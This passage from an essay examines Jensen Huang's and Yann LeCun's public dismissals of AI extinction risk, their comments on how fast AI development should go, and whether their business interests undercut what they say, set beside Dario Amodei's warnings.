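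Jensen Huang has consistently dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he called it "complete nonsense" in July and a "distraction" not grounded in science on 24 September. He has varied more on speed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that his advice at a conference in mid-September was "Run as fast as you can". He told CBS viewers that companies should go as fast as they can "but not faster than we should", and that concerns about safety were legitimate. He may have changed his message for a more anxious audience, or just given a fuller answer in a longer interview.

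Huang also told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Taken literally, that is overprecision, since nobody can rule out every disaster. But people often say 0% when they mean something isn't worth worrying about, and he was talking about one date rather than AI in general. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. Nvidia's investments in other AI companies fit that description, though they show confidence in demand for AI rather than a considered view of catastrophe.

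LeCun also has a company to run and an opinion that suits it. Neither man's interests show that he doubts what he says, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't show that Amodei doubts his warnings. A private message that contradicted the public statements, as Henry Blodget's did, would be much stronger evidence against any of them.
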